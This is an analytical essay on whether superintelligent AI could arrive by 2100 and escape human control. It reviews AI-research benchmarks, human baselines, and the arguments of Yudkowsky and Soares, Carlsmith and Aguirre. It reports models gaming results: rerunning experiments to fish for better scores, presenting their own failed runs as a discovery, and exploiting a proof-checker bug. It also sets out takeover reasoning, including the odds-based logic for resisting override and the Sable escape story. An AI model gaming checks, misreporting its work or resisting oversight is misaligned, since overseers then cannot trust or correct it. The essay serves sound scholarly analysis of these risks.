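AI could also do some of the research. Training a person to do research takes years, while a company can start more copies of an AI researcher by moving computing power from other work. Genewein and colleagues estimate that running 18 times as many copies might take hours to arrange, or weeks if the company had to install new hardware. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the same budget would pay for 18 times as many copies after a little over a year. The extra researchers would still have to wait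 for experiments, and would compete with those experiments for computing power.

Having many AI agents is not yet equivalent to having many researchers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. It is less clear what they could contribute to research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training AI. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

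GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, still could not fully match the human method.

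Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, although they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their test covers only one invention. The test is good evidence against assuming that AI already makes up for declining productivity, but weak evidence about what AI researchers will be able to do in 2050.

### Work that a computer cannot check

Epoch AI has tested models on work that its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders scored each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

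*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. GPT-6 Astra had done far better on problems with definite answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

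A careful researcher would notice some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

Hong reported that no model met the employee standard in the November round either, although it included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, the same as its predecessor in October, while Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Two Claude models did analyze a data center about as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better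 work by people.

That preference matters because developers need to judge an AI's work to improve it. People can do this while the work is at or below their own level, but it takes time. Once AI is well beyond them, they may not be able to tell which of two results is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and suggest using AI to help judge, but an AI that prefers its own inferior work would do this poorly.

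A flawed test can also teach AI the wrong thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the program that checked the proofs, which let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The researchers who ran the study think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters.

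The objection is that AI may become superhuman wherever success is easy to measure but stay near human level elsewhere. Such an AI would not be far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so step 4 would be false.

However, AI has closed some earlier gaps quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. But a game can be clearly won or lost, so this is weak evidence about work that can't be. Image generation is a better example. US adults could identify AI images from early versions of Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but Epoch AI found that they could do so only 54 percent of the time for models released since 2025, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

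The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance work, is better evidence still because people judge every result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent, about twice the score of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.2 has since scored well above that. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, finds that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts.

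So progress has spread to at least some work that a computer cannot easily check. But most of the evidence is about AI catching up with people, and people can still recognize good work at that level. It is unclear whether training can take AI far past the point where people can judge its work. This is a stronger objection to step 4 than any shortage of chips.

### A decision to stop

Many people want governments to prevent superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would make a ban law, but Congress has not passed it.

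A US ban would reach a large part of the industry. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. An agreement between those two countries could therefore cover more than four-fifths of the total. Inspectors would still have to find the computers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database of 86 sites, covers an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Smuggling is also a problem. Stewart reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia.

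Enforcing a ban would become harder as algorithms improved. Huawei's data center in Horinger, China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the computing needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds every year, then in two and a half years Horinger could do what now takes all of Colossus 2. After ten years, the same work would take about 1/59,000 of the computing it takes today. A rule that applied only to training runs above a fixed size would soon miss dangerous systems. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, or restrict research on algorithms as well. A working ban would itself slow improvements in algorithms, which would give inspectors more time.

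Countries would also need a reason to keep to the agreement. Genewein and colleagues point out that a state that gives up a powerful technology may lose influence to rivals that keep it, and that developers can move to places with weaker rules. They call coordinated international regulation "an elusive, perhaps unrealistic, target". But they also think a large accident or a credible near miss could make further development politically impossible, even if it were technically feasible. Public opinion might then matter more than competition, at least for a while.

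### What would rule out superintelligence by 2100

Slow experiments, declining research productivity, and shortages of data, money and computing power would mostly delay superintelligence. They would delay it past 2100 only if they reduced growth almost to nothing or made further gains in ability extraordinarily expensive.

Even if research continued, step 4 would also fail if computers could not form basic new concepts, or if developers never found a way to train AI far beyond human ability at work they cannot reliably judge. Current models give some reason to worry about both limits, but either one would rule out step 4 only if no new method that researchers try over the next 74 years overcame it.

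A ban could prevent superintelligence by 2100 only if it stayed effective for most of the century, and it would do so by making step 1 false.

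## The case that the human standard of comparison also rises

Even if AI research produces machines far more capable than the people of 2016, the people of 2100 will have had 84 years to improve as well. They will have better tools, many of which may be AI. Premise 5, that people will not have advanced comparably, therefore needs evidence of its own.

### Bostrom's dated threshold

Bostrom's 2014 book allows for human progress by defining collective superintelligence relative to "current" systems, meaning those of the early twenty-first century. Humanity's collective intelligence has grown enormously since prehistory, so he thinks present-day humanity could count as approaching superintelligence "relative to a Pleistocene baseline". The Pleistocene ended about 11,700 years ago, and people near its end had much the same brains as people today. Most of the growth since then must have come from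 larger populations and from what people have invented and taught one another.

One reader in an online group that read the book in 2014 found this definition strange. The reader asked why, if superintelligence is the level at which something special happens, that level should depend on the date or differ between individuals and groups. The reader also asked why organizations, which have long been able to do more than any one person, had not gone through an intelligence explosion.

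Another member replied that Bostrom's real concern was a system that could overpower everyone else alive at the time. An AI built in 2100 might be superintelligent relative to the people of 2014 but "stupid relative to 2100 humans". That AI would concern Bostrom much less, unless the same technology might later produce one far more capable than its contemporaries. Walmart and South Korea can do far more than any individual, but each has rivals of its own kind and is unlikely to far surpass them all.

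This is the right answer for the question of control, because the people who have to stop a dangerous machine live alongside it, and how it compares with people in 2014 makes no difference to them. The exception also matters, because AI that only matches the people of 2100 could still be improving faster than they are.

Bostrom also used a fixed human baseline. In his chart of how AI might overtake people, it is a horizontal line representing a typical adult with the information sources and technology available in developed countries in 2014. The line for human civilization as a whole is also flat. Above it is "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity at the time.

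Members of the reading group objected that both human lines should slope upward. They also noted that a more capable civilization would make it harder for an AI to reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. A level based on humanity in 2014 would stay fixed, so AI could be strongly superintelligent by that standard while people were still doing most of the work of improving it. Treating the lines as flat makes little difference if AI passes both within weeks, but it would be badly wrong over several decades.

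### People together with their tools

Magnus Vinding makes a broader case for counting tools in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a point-by-point reply to Gloor's essay. By intelligence, Gloor means the ability to achieve goals. Vinding answers that this ability does not belong to brains alone, because what people can achieve depends on their technology and culture. He accuses writers on superintelligence of switching between this broad meaning and the much narrower one of cognitive skill.

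Vinding asks the reader to imagine that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and power plants would produce no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly, but many machines already run at 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency can double only once or twice. He also points out that computing power grew exponentially for decades while economic growth stayed fairly steady or even declined a little.

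These limits apply to what a mind can do in the physical world. A machine could still be far better than people at proving theorems or planning a campaign, so the limits are a weak objection to step 4, which concerns cognitive tasks. They are a stronger objection to premise 6, that a large lead in ability brings power.

Vinding's criticism of forecasts applies more directly to the human baseline. Müller and Bostrom asked survey respondents when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. But the professions keep changing. Two hundred years ago nearly everyone farmed, while today only a few percent of people in developed countries do. As machines take over some jobs, people move to others that machines cannot yet do. Even jobs that keep the same name change, as a doctor's has over the last century. Vinding thought some of the new jobs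 might stay beyond the ability of machines for centuries, including those that depend on looking like a real, empathetic human being.

Some of his examples are weak. In 2018 he listed meaningful conversation among the things that computers could not do, but chatbots can now do it. Jobs that people keep because customers prefer a human are also poor evidence about ability, since a waiter may be safe from automation for that reason without being better than a machine at any cognitive task. The general point still holds: a forecast about "most professions" is unclear unless it includes a year.

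Vinding also argues that superintelligence already exists by some definitions. Gloor describes it as systems "vastly smarter than human experts in virtually all respects". If "smarter" means better at achieving goals, the world economy qualifies, because it does things that no expert could do alone. No single person knows how to make even a pencil from scratch, since the knowledge and equipment are spread across many people and firms. Vinding concludes that a single machine is very unlikely to become more powerful than the whole civilization of people and machines around it, though he does not dismiss the risk.

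The economist E. Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research took a similar position in a talk at Harvard in November 2025, saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, 2025). His examples show that groups can improve through better organization as well as better machines. Under the Japanese system of *kaizen*, for example, factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them find improvements at their own stations.

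Weyl also gives a reason to think the human baseline could fall. Groups depend on common knowledge, meaning things everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. He argues that censorship in China and divisive social media in the West both damage it. People in 2100 could therefore be worse than people in 2016 at agreeing on how to use their tools, even if those tools are much better.

AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, but no current group reaches it. A group also cannot gain every ability by adding members. A company with 100,000 employees cannot answer an unexpected question faster than its quickest employee can think, and hiring more people does not help with a proof that none of them can understand.

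The claim that humanity is already superintelligent is persuasive largely because it compares a group with an individual. The people of 2100 will also be a group, so control depends on how AI compares with their whole civilization. Vinding and Weyl are right that this is a much higher standard than one unaided expert, but neither shows that it will rise as fast as AI improves.

Genewein and colleagues expect the human standard to rise more slowly than AI capabilities. Faster computers also help people collect and process more data, but AI benefits "disproportionately" because its advantages over brains grow with computing power. They also find it plausible that the culture of superintelligent systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture does now, since AI systems could share what they learn directly with each other. If so, the cultural development that raised people so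 far above their Pleistocene ancestors would then favor AI.

### Definitions with a date

One way to deal with changing professions is to put a year in the definition. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, did this for Open Philanthropy, an organization that funds work on problems it considers important. He wanted a term for AI that would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and called it transformative AI. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI can meet in any of three ways:

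- **Science.** It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a change.
- **Jobs.** It can do the tasks that "currently (in 2016)" make up most full-time jobs or earn more than half of all wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- **AI technology itself.** It can be the main cause of the change directly, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

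In 2016, Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. The date in the jobs test makes that forecast easier to check, because nobody has to guess which jobs people will have in 2036.

But an AI could pass the jobs test without being ahead of the people alive at the time. Machines in rich countries now do most of the farm work that occupied nearly everyone in 1800. People still drive and repair these machines, so they would not quite pass an 1800 version of the test, but they come close, and farmers can easily switch them off. Karnofsky himself noted that people and AI scientists might make faster progress together than the AI scientists would alone, even if the AI no longer needed human help.

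Genewein and colleagues include a date in a much more demanding definition of ASI. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must do so in about a tenth of the time, and for virtually any kind of task. A group of 30,000 experts would put in 300,000 years of work, and the AI would have about one year to do better. Harris's imaginary machine, which does 20,000 years of work in a week, would do that much work in 15 weeks. An AI might therefore meet the definition through speed alone, at least on problems that do not require slow experiments.

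The limit on technology also keeps the definition of ASI from being impossible to meet. If people could use any tools, they could match ASI on every task by first building an ASI and then handing it the task, so no system would ever count as ASI. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting with the technology of 2010 could not build one in ten years. The group can still invent things along the way, so the baseline, though fixed, is well above what people could do in 2010. Real researchers got as far as AlphaGo in those ten years, and tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem might get further.

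Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition with a moving baseline, "human obsolescence", under which an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. This could be a much higher standard than their fixed-date definition, because people might still add something useful long after an AI had met that one. They prefer the fixed-date definition, partly because people would still have to use the AI for it to produce anything they found worthwhile, so "obsolescence" would be misleading.

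| Definition | Whom the AI has to match or beat | Date or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's collective superintelligence | Any group or other cognitive system | Early twenty-first century |
| Müller and Bostrom's human-level AI | A typical person in most professions | No date |
| Karnofsky's jobs test | Workers, at about the same cost | Jobs of 2016 |
| Genewein and colleagues' ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Technology of 2010, plus what they invent |
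| Genewein and colleagues' alternative | A large group of people working with the AI | **The AI itself** |

The last definition is the closest to a test of whether people can keep up, but it does not test for control. A pocket calculator already meets it for long multiplication, because a person's help adds nothing, yet anyone can turn the calculator off. People might also contribute a good deal to an AI's work and still be unable to stop it.

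The choice of baseline would also matter in law. If a ban on superintelligence, such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, compared AI with people in the year it passed, by 2060 it might forbid systems that people could easily match with their everyday tools. Under a moving baseline, the limit would rise as those tools improved, so a company could make its next model legal by first selling the current one to everybody. The moving baseline is closer to what people fear about superintelligence, but regulators would find the fixed one much easier to enforce.

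### A worked comparison

The two baselines can be far apart. Suppose an expert in 2016 scores 1 on some broad measure of cognitive work and the AI of 2100 scores 100. Step 4 is then true, no matter how people have changed by then.

If experts in 2100 score 80 with the tools they have, an AI that scores 100 leads them by only 1.25 to 1, and premise 5 is false. But if they score 2, the same AI leads them by 50 to 1, and premise 5 is true. We can't tell which case is real from the AI's hundredfold lead over the people of 2016.

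To go from 1 to 80 in 84 years, people would have to improve by about 5.4 percent a year. At 0.8 percent a year, they would reach 2. At 2 percent, they would reach a little over 5, and the AI would still be ahead by about 19 to 1. Some human improvement is therefore not enough to make premise 5 false.

Nobody has a scale that measures all cognitive work like this, and even a good one would not show how much a given lead helps. Vinding cites the results of DeepMind's AlphaZero against other strong programs. In 100 games of chess, it won 28 and drew 72. It won 60 games of Go and lost 40, and in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it won 90 and lost 8. A lead of 1.25 to 1 might likewise guarantee victory in one kind of contest and help very little in another.

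It is also worth asking how people could get to 80. Suppose that the score measures speed, that their main tool is the AI itself, and that they do a share *s* of each job at the speed of 2016 while the AI does the rest 100 times as fast. Their score is then:

score = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/100)

A score of 80 requires *s* to be about 0.25 percent. A job that took an expert 40 hours in 2016 would then take half an hour, with people working for six minutes and the AI for the other 24. If people did a tenth of the work themselves, perhaps to check it properly, their score would drop to about 9. At a score of 2, they would be doing nearly half the work.

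The formula leaves out any improvement people make to the quality of the work. If Karnofsky is right that people and AI might make faster progress together, the team could score above 100, and experiments comparing teams with AI alone can test this. But if people contribute mainly by doing part of the work at their own speed, they can stay close to the AI only by leaving almost all of the work to it.

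### When the tools are the AI

In the example, people who score 80 rely on the AI for more than 99 percent of the work. That work belongs on their side of the comparison only if the AI does what they want. Whether it will do so is in dispute, so using the score of 80 to show that people will keep control assumes the conclusion. Similarly, a government can count its army as part of its strength against a foreign enemy, but not when judging whether it would survive a military coup.

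Vinding doubts that a machine with great cognitive powers could outdo humanity, because it would be surrounded by technology that people designed for their own purposes and that is "controlled by humans". That was a fair description of power plants and engineering software in 2018, but it would be much less safe to assume human control if AI ran the power plants and wrote the software.

The history of human progress is weaker evidence here than it first appears. Writing and slide rules, which have no aims of their own, made people far more capable than their ancestors. A tool that can pursue its own aims adds to people's abilities only as long as it cooperates.

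However, leaving all AI off the human side would also be a mistake, because it assumes that every AI would stop cooperating at once. According to Genewein and colleagues, advanced AI systems might form huge collectives of nearly identical copies that share everything they learn, or a varied population of specialists that compete as firms do in a market. People would have a much better chance of finding reliable help in the second case. Weyl, as the Harvard Gazette reports, wants engineers to keep AI closely tied to human institutions because he thinks that separating it from people removes the feedback that keeps it stable. His advice on how to build AI helps only if developers follow it.

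A fairer comparison would count whatever people could still use if the AI in question stopped cooperating. That includes ordinary software, as well as older models or other companies' models that people have good reason to trust and can run on computers the newer AI does not control. Suppose people in the example have kept an older AI that works 60 times as fast as an expert of 2016. If they still do 0.25 percent of each job themselves, they score about 52, and the newer AI leads by 1.9 to 1. If they have only ordinary software, and it gets them to 2, the newer AI leads by 50 to 1 once it stops working for them, compared with 1.25 to 1 before.

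## The case that AI far beyond people would escape their control

In the worked comparison, the AI of 2100 had a lead of only 1.25 to 1 while it worked for people, and up to 50 to 1 once it stopped. Some writers think that an AI far enough ahead would almost certainly stop working for people, who could then do nothing about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they describe ASI as "smarter than humanity collectively". That is in effect a moving baseline, so their definition already includes premise 5, that people have not kept up. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

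Their argument has four steps:

1. Capable AI will pursue goals.
2. Training does not reliably give it the goals that its developers intend.
3. Almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running and to acquire resources.
4. A much more capable agent wins the conflict with people that follows.

The first three steps support premise 7, that the AI acts against human wishes. The fourth is a version of premise 6, that a large lead in ability brings power.

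### Why an AI would act against human wishes

Yudkowsky and Soares use "goal" to describe how a system behaves, not what it feels. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces and sets traps, and they call that wanting to win. Training rewards success, and systems that steer toward an outcome succeed more often, so they expect training to produce such systems. Companies also have commercial reasons to build AI agents that work toward a goal on their own. This makes the first step of the argument, that AI will have goals, convincing for AI that developers train to finish long tasks. It is less clear that such an AI would have one stable aim behind everything it does, which the later steps seem to require.

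For the second step, they point out that engineers do not write a model's behavior directly. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who survived and reproduced but left their descendants with a craving for ice cream. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise acquire strange goals that make it helpful only in the situations it met in training. Kraus replies that AI developers, unlike evolution, can pause the process, test the model on difficult cases and change what they don't like.

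Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubts that such tests can settle the matter. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares advanced AI to a psychopath who knows what other people consider right and can act accordingly without caring about it. Aguirre accepts that a completely obedient AGI is conceivable, but says nobody knows how to build one. These are good reasons to think developers cannot guarantee an AI's goals, but they do not show that developers will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for that further claim mostly by analogy.

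The third step is the most precise. Suppose that people will override an AI with probability p, and that it achieves V of its goal if they leave it alone and W if they override it. On average it achieves:

(1 − p)V + pW

If the AI lowers p by d, its average result rises by d(V − W). This is a gain for any goal where V is greater than W, whether the goal is making money or curing cancer, even if the AI does not aim to hurt anyone.

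*The Veto Variable* (2026) says this reasoning applies only if the AI treats its goal as settled, the goal doesn't depend on the survival and welfare of the people who hold the veto, and the AI sees no value in an override as a correction. An AI that takes an override as evidence of its own mistake may expect W to be higher than V, in which case it has no reason to resist. An AI whose goal is human welfare would also have no reason to remove people, but it might still arrange matters so that they never use their veto, leaving them with the formal right to overrule it but not the practical ability.

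An AI that resists also risks losing what it would gain by cooperating. According to a summary of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over the world easily, and without it the AI faces a harder choice. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one 0. If continued cooperation is worth 80, the AI should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is above 80 percent. If cooperation is worth 10, a chance just over 10 percent is enough. An AI only slightly ahead of people might never reach an 80 percent chance. The third step therefore depends on the fourth, because an AI has much less reason to attempt a takeover that might fail.

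### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into parts and gives each one a probability. He asks whether the following will all be true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. The AI also makes plans, and it understands what gaining power over people would achieve.
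2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and collectively cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
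6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true. Carlsmith's result was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. If all six premises were equally likely, each would have to be about 61 percent likely to give 5 percent, or about 68 percent likely to give 10 percent. Someone can therefore think each premise is more likely than not and still expect people to keep control. Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. An argument with six equally likely premises reaches that figure only if each is about 99.9 percent likely.

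Carlsmith's version is easier to defend because it assumes less. It does not require recursive self-improvement or a single AI that dominates the world. Its first premise also does not require AI that is far better than people at virtually everything, so people could lose control before anyone built a superintelligence. Carlsmith distinguishes this danger from others that are hard to clean up, such as nuclear contamination, because the AI would be working against the people trying to stop it.

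### Losing control without hostility

In a later paper, *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people could lose control even of an AI that shared their aims. He thinks meaningful control has five requirements:

- **Comprehensibility.** People can understand what the system is doing and why.
- **Goal modification.** They can change its aims.
- **Behavioral boundaries.** They can set limits that it will not cross.
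- **Decision override.** They can reverse a particular decision.
- **Emergency shutdown.** They can turn it off.

He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten 40-hour weeks. Even an executive who never slept could personally check only 2 percent of the work as the staff produce it. The staff mean well, but they cannot wait weeks for every answer. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that they find ways to work around the executive until the company can run without one.

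Competition makes loss of control more likely. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes an executive whose rivals already use AI advisers, and a military commander whose enemy does. Both repeatedly find that the AI's advice is good, and anyone who stops to examine it falls behind. Eventually the executive and the commander do little more than click to approve it. By then, Aguirre thinks, turning the AI off would be about as practical as turning off the internet.

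People have handed over power temporarily before. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) discusses the dictators whom the Roman Republic appointed in emergencies, and notes that such powers tend to expand when the conditions that keep them in check weaken. A dictator's advantage over other Romans was also limited, whereas a superintelligence could overcome its restrictions, so they would hold only if it accepted them. It might accept them because human trust is useful to it, but that reason would last only as long as it needed the trust.

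Aguirre adds an argument from complexity, based on Ashby's law of requisite variety. This principle from the study of control systems holds roughly that a controller needs as many different responses as there are different disturbances to correct. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern would not control it. He says the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact".

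The law does not support a claim that strong. How much variety a controller needs depends on what it is trying to control. A thermostat with two settings can keep a room warm without tracking the air molecules in it, and a person who only wants to stop a machine needs one working switch. Speed and complexity make an AI incomprehensible and make it hopeless to review its decisions one at a time, but they do not by themselves stop people from enforcing boundaries or shutting it down. For people to lose those powers too, Aguirre's argument requires either an AI that resists or a society too dependent on it to turn it off.

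The conclusion also depends on what counts as control. Kraus notes that today's chatbots are still largely opaque, so if all five requirements are necessary, people already lack meaningful control of them, even though their operators can switch them off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead defines control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. By that standard, the slow executive is still in control if the company keeps delivering what he wants, and people could lose some control to AI far below superintelligence. Neither definition quite matches an ASI beyond human control, which people cannot correct, restrain or stop. The slow executive's company would fit that description only if it could ignore an order to close.

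### Why better tools might not be enough

People who accept this argument answer the moving baseline objection by saying that tools make people more capable only while people understand and direct them. The speed and memory of the human brain stay the same, so the more work people pass to faster machines, the smaller the share they can direct.

Yudkowsky and Soares favor research on making people smarter, but they do not expect it to close the gap with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that screens already deliver information to the brain about as fast as it can use it. A useful implant would have to load skills and experience directly, and nobody knows how the brain stores those. Even if someone could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They compare enhanced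 humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which would not have kept up with the Model T.

This is a good argument against enhancement, but the comparison leaves out the drivers. Cars replaced horses but stayed under human control because people drove them. The two sides disagree about whether the humans of 2100 are more like the horses or the drivers, and the relative speed of horses and cars does not settle that.

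People might also use AI that they have reason to trust, such as the older model in the worked comparison, to monitor a newer one. Aguirre replies with another story about the fern. It charms a first grader, who writes instructions for a second grader, who passes them to a third grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each handover seems to work, but the company does what the fern wants only if its executives happen to care about ferns. The story assumes that each link can only persuade the next. Developers can also retrain a model, although retraining is unreliable according to the second step of the argument.

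Yudkowsky and Soares expect the other AI systems to be no more trustworthy, and think they might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent collusion on that scale. There could easily be billions of capable AI agents by the time a superintelligence exists, and it would need to win over, defeat or evade most of them. So this camp does argue for premise 5, but its argument is much stronger if people have only ordinary software to help them than if some AI is still on their side.

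### From intelligence to power

The usual support for premise 6 is a comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Nick Bostrom made this comparison in a 2015 radio interview, which Brock (2026) criticizes in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*. Bostrom said that humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent, and that machines that exceed human intelligence could be very powerful relative to humans.

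Carlsmith calls a version of this argument with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human with no education or tools would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so brains alone do not explain human dominance. People can also shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. Brock objects that the comparison supplies "a picture of helplessness" but does not identify the abilities that would put people in the gorillas' position, or explain how those abilities would become power over people who resist.

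One way to avoid the complaint is to include power in the definition of intelligence. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines an AI more intelligent than all humans as one that can decide what happens even if people actively oppose it. This makes premise 6 true by definition, but nothing in the case for continued progress shows that AI will be intelligent in that sense. Carlsmith instead uses intelligence to mean skills such as planning, learning and communicating, so he still has to argue for a link between those skills and power.

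The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, doubts that intelligence and power are closely linked. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin may be the most intelligent people alive. If it means skill with abstract concepts, physicists should be running the world. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the market, which he thinks is more likely than one AI outwitting the world.

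One of Patel's readers replies that this should not reassure anyone, because an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a collective. That seems right. Patel has replaced superhuman cunning with economic competition as the mechanism for losing control, and competition also leads Aguirre's executives to hand over their decisions. Competition is better understood than superhuman cunning, because firms have been displacing one another for centuries.

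Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more violent mechanism in a story about an AI called Sable. It gets past its safeguards, steals a copy of itself and runs it unmonitored. It then gains access to biology laboratories, starts a pandemic, and improves itself until it can invent microscopic factories that build copies of themselves. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI without a body could take over robots by hacking, or might need only a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory.

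Kraus reads the same story as a list of places where people could stop Sable, for example by guarding the model and the laboratories better. If a plan has eight independent steps that each have an 80 percent chance of working, the whole plan has a 17 percent chance. An AI that could try ten such plans independently would have an 84 percent chance that at least one worked. But failures are rarely independent, because once people notice one failed plan, they are on guard against others. How much an AI's cleverness helps it depends heavily on whether it gets a second try.

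Kraus also objects that the people in the story barely react. At the start, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet nobody seriously tests its safety or suspects AI of causing the disasters that follow. That is hard to believe now that METR has investigated a real break-in by OpenAI's agents. However, people who suspect an AI may still be unable to stop it.

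### What no intelligence can predict or skip

Some limits on prediction apply to any mind. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson discuss chaotic systems, in which a small measurement error grows exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only ten doublings, or about 20 days, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by about 40. Detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson think parts of human behavior may be unpredictable for the same reason, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long time.

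Computing time sets another limit. To describe the 28 electrons in a small unit of salt exactly, on a grid with ten points in each direction, a computer would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and the more accurate ones take longer to compute. For ten times as many electrons, one common method takes about 1,000 times as long, and a more accurate one takes about 10,000 times as long. A superintelligence might find better approximations, but a good one need not exist for every problem, so it could not always design a new material or organism without testing it.

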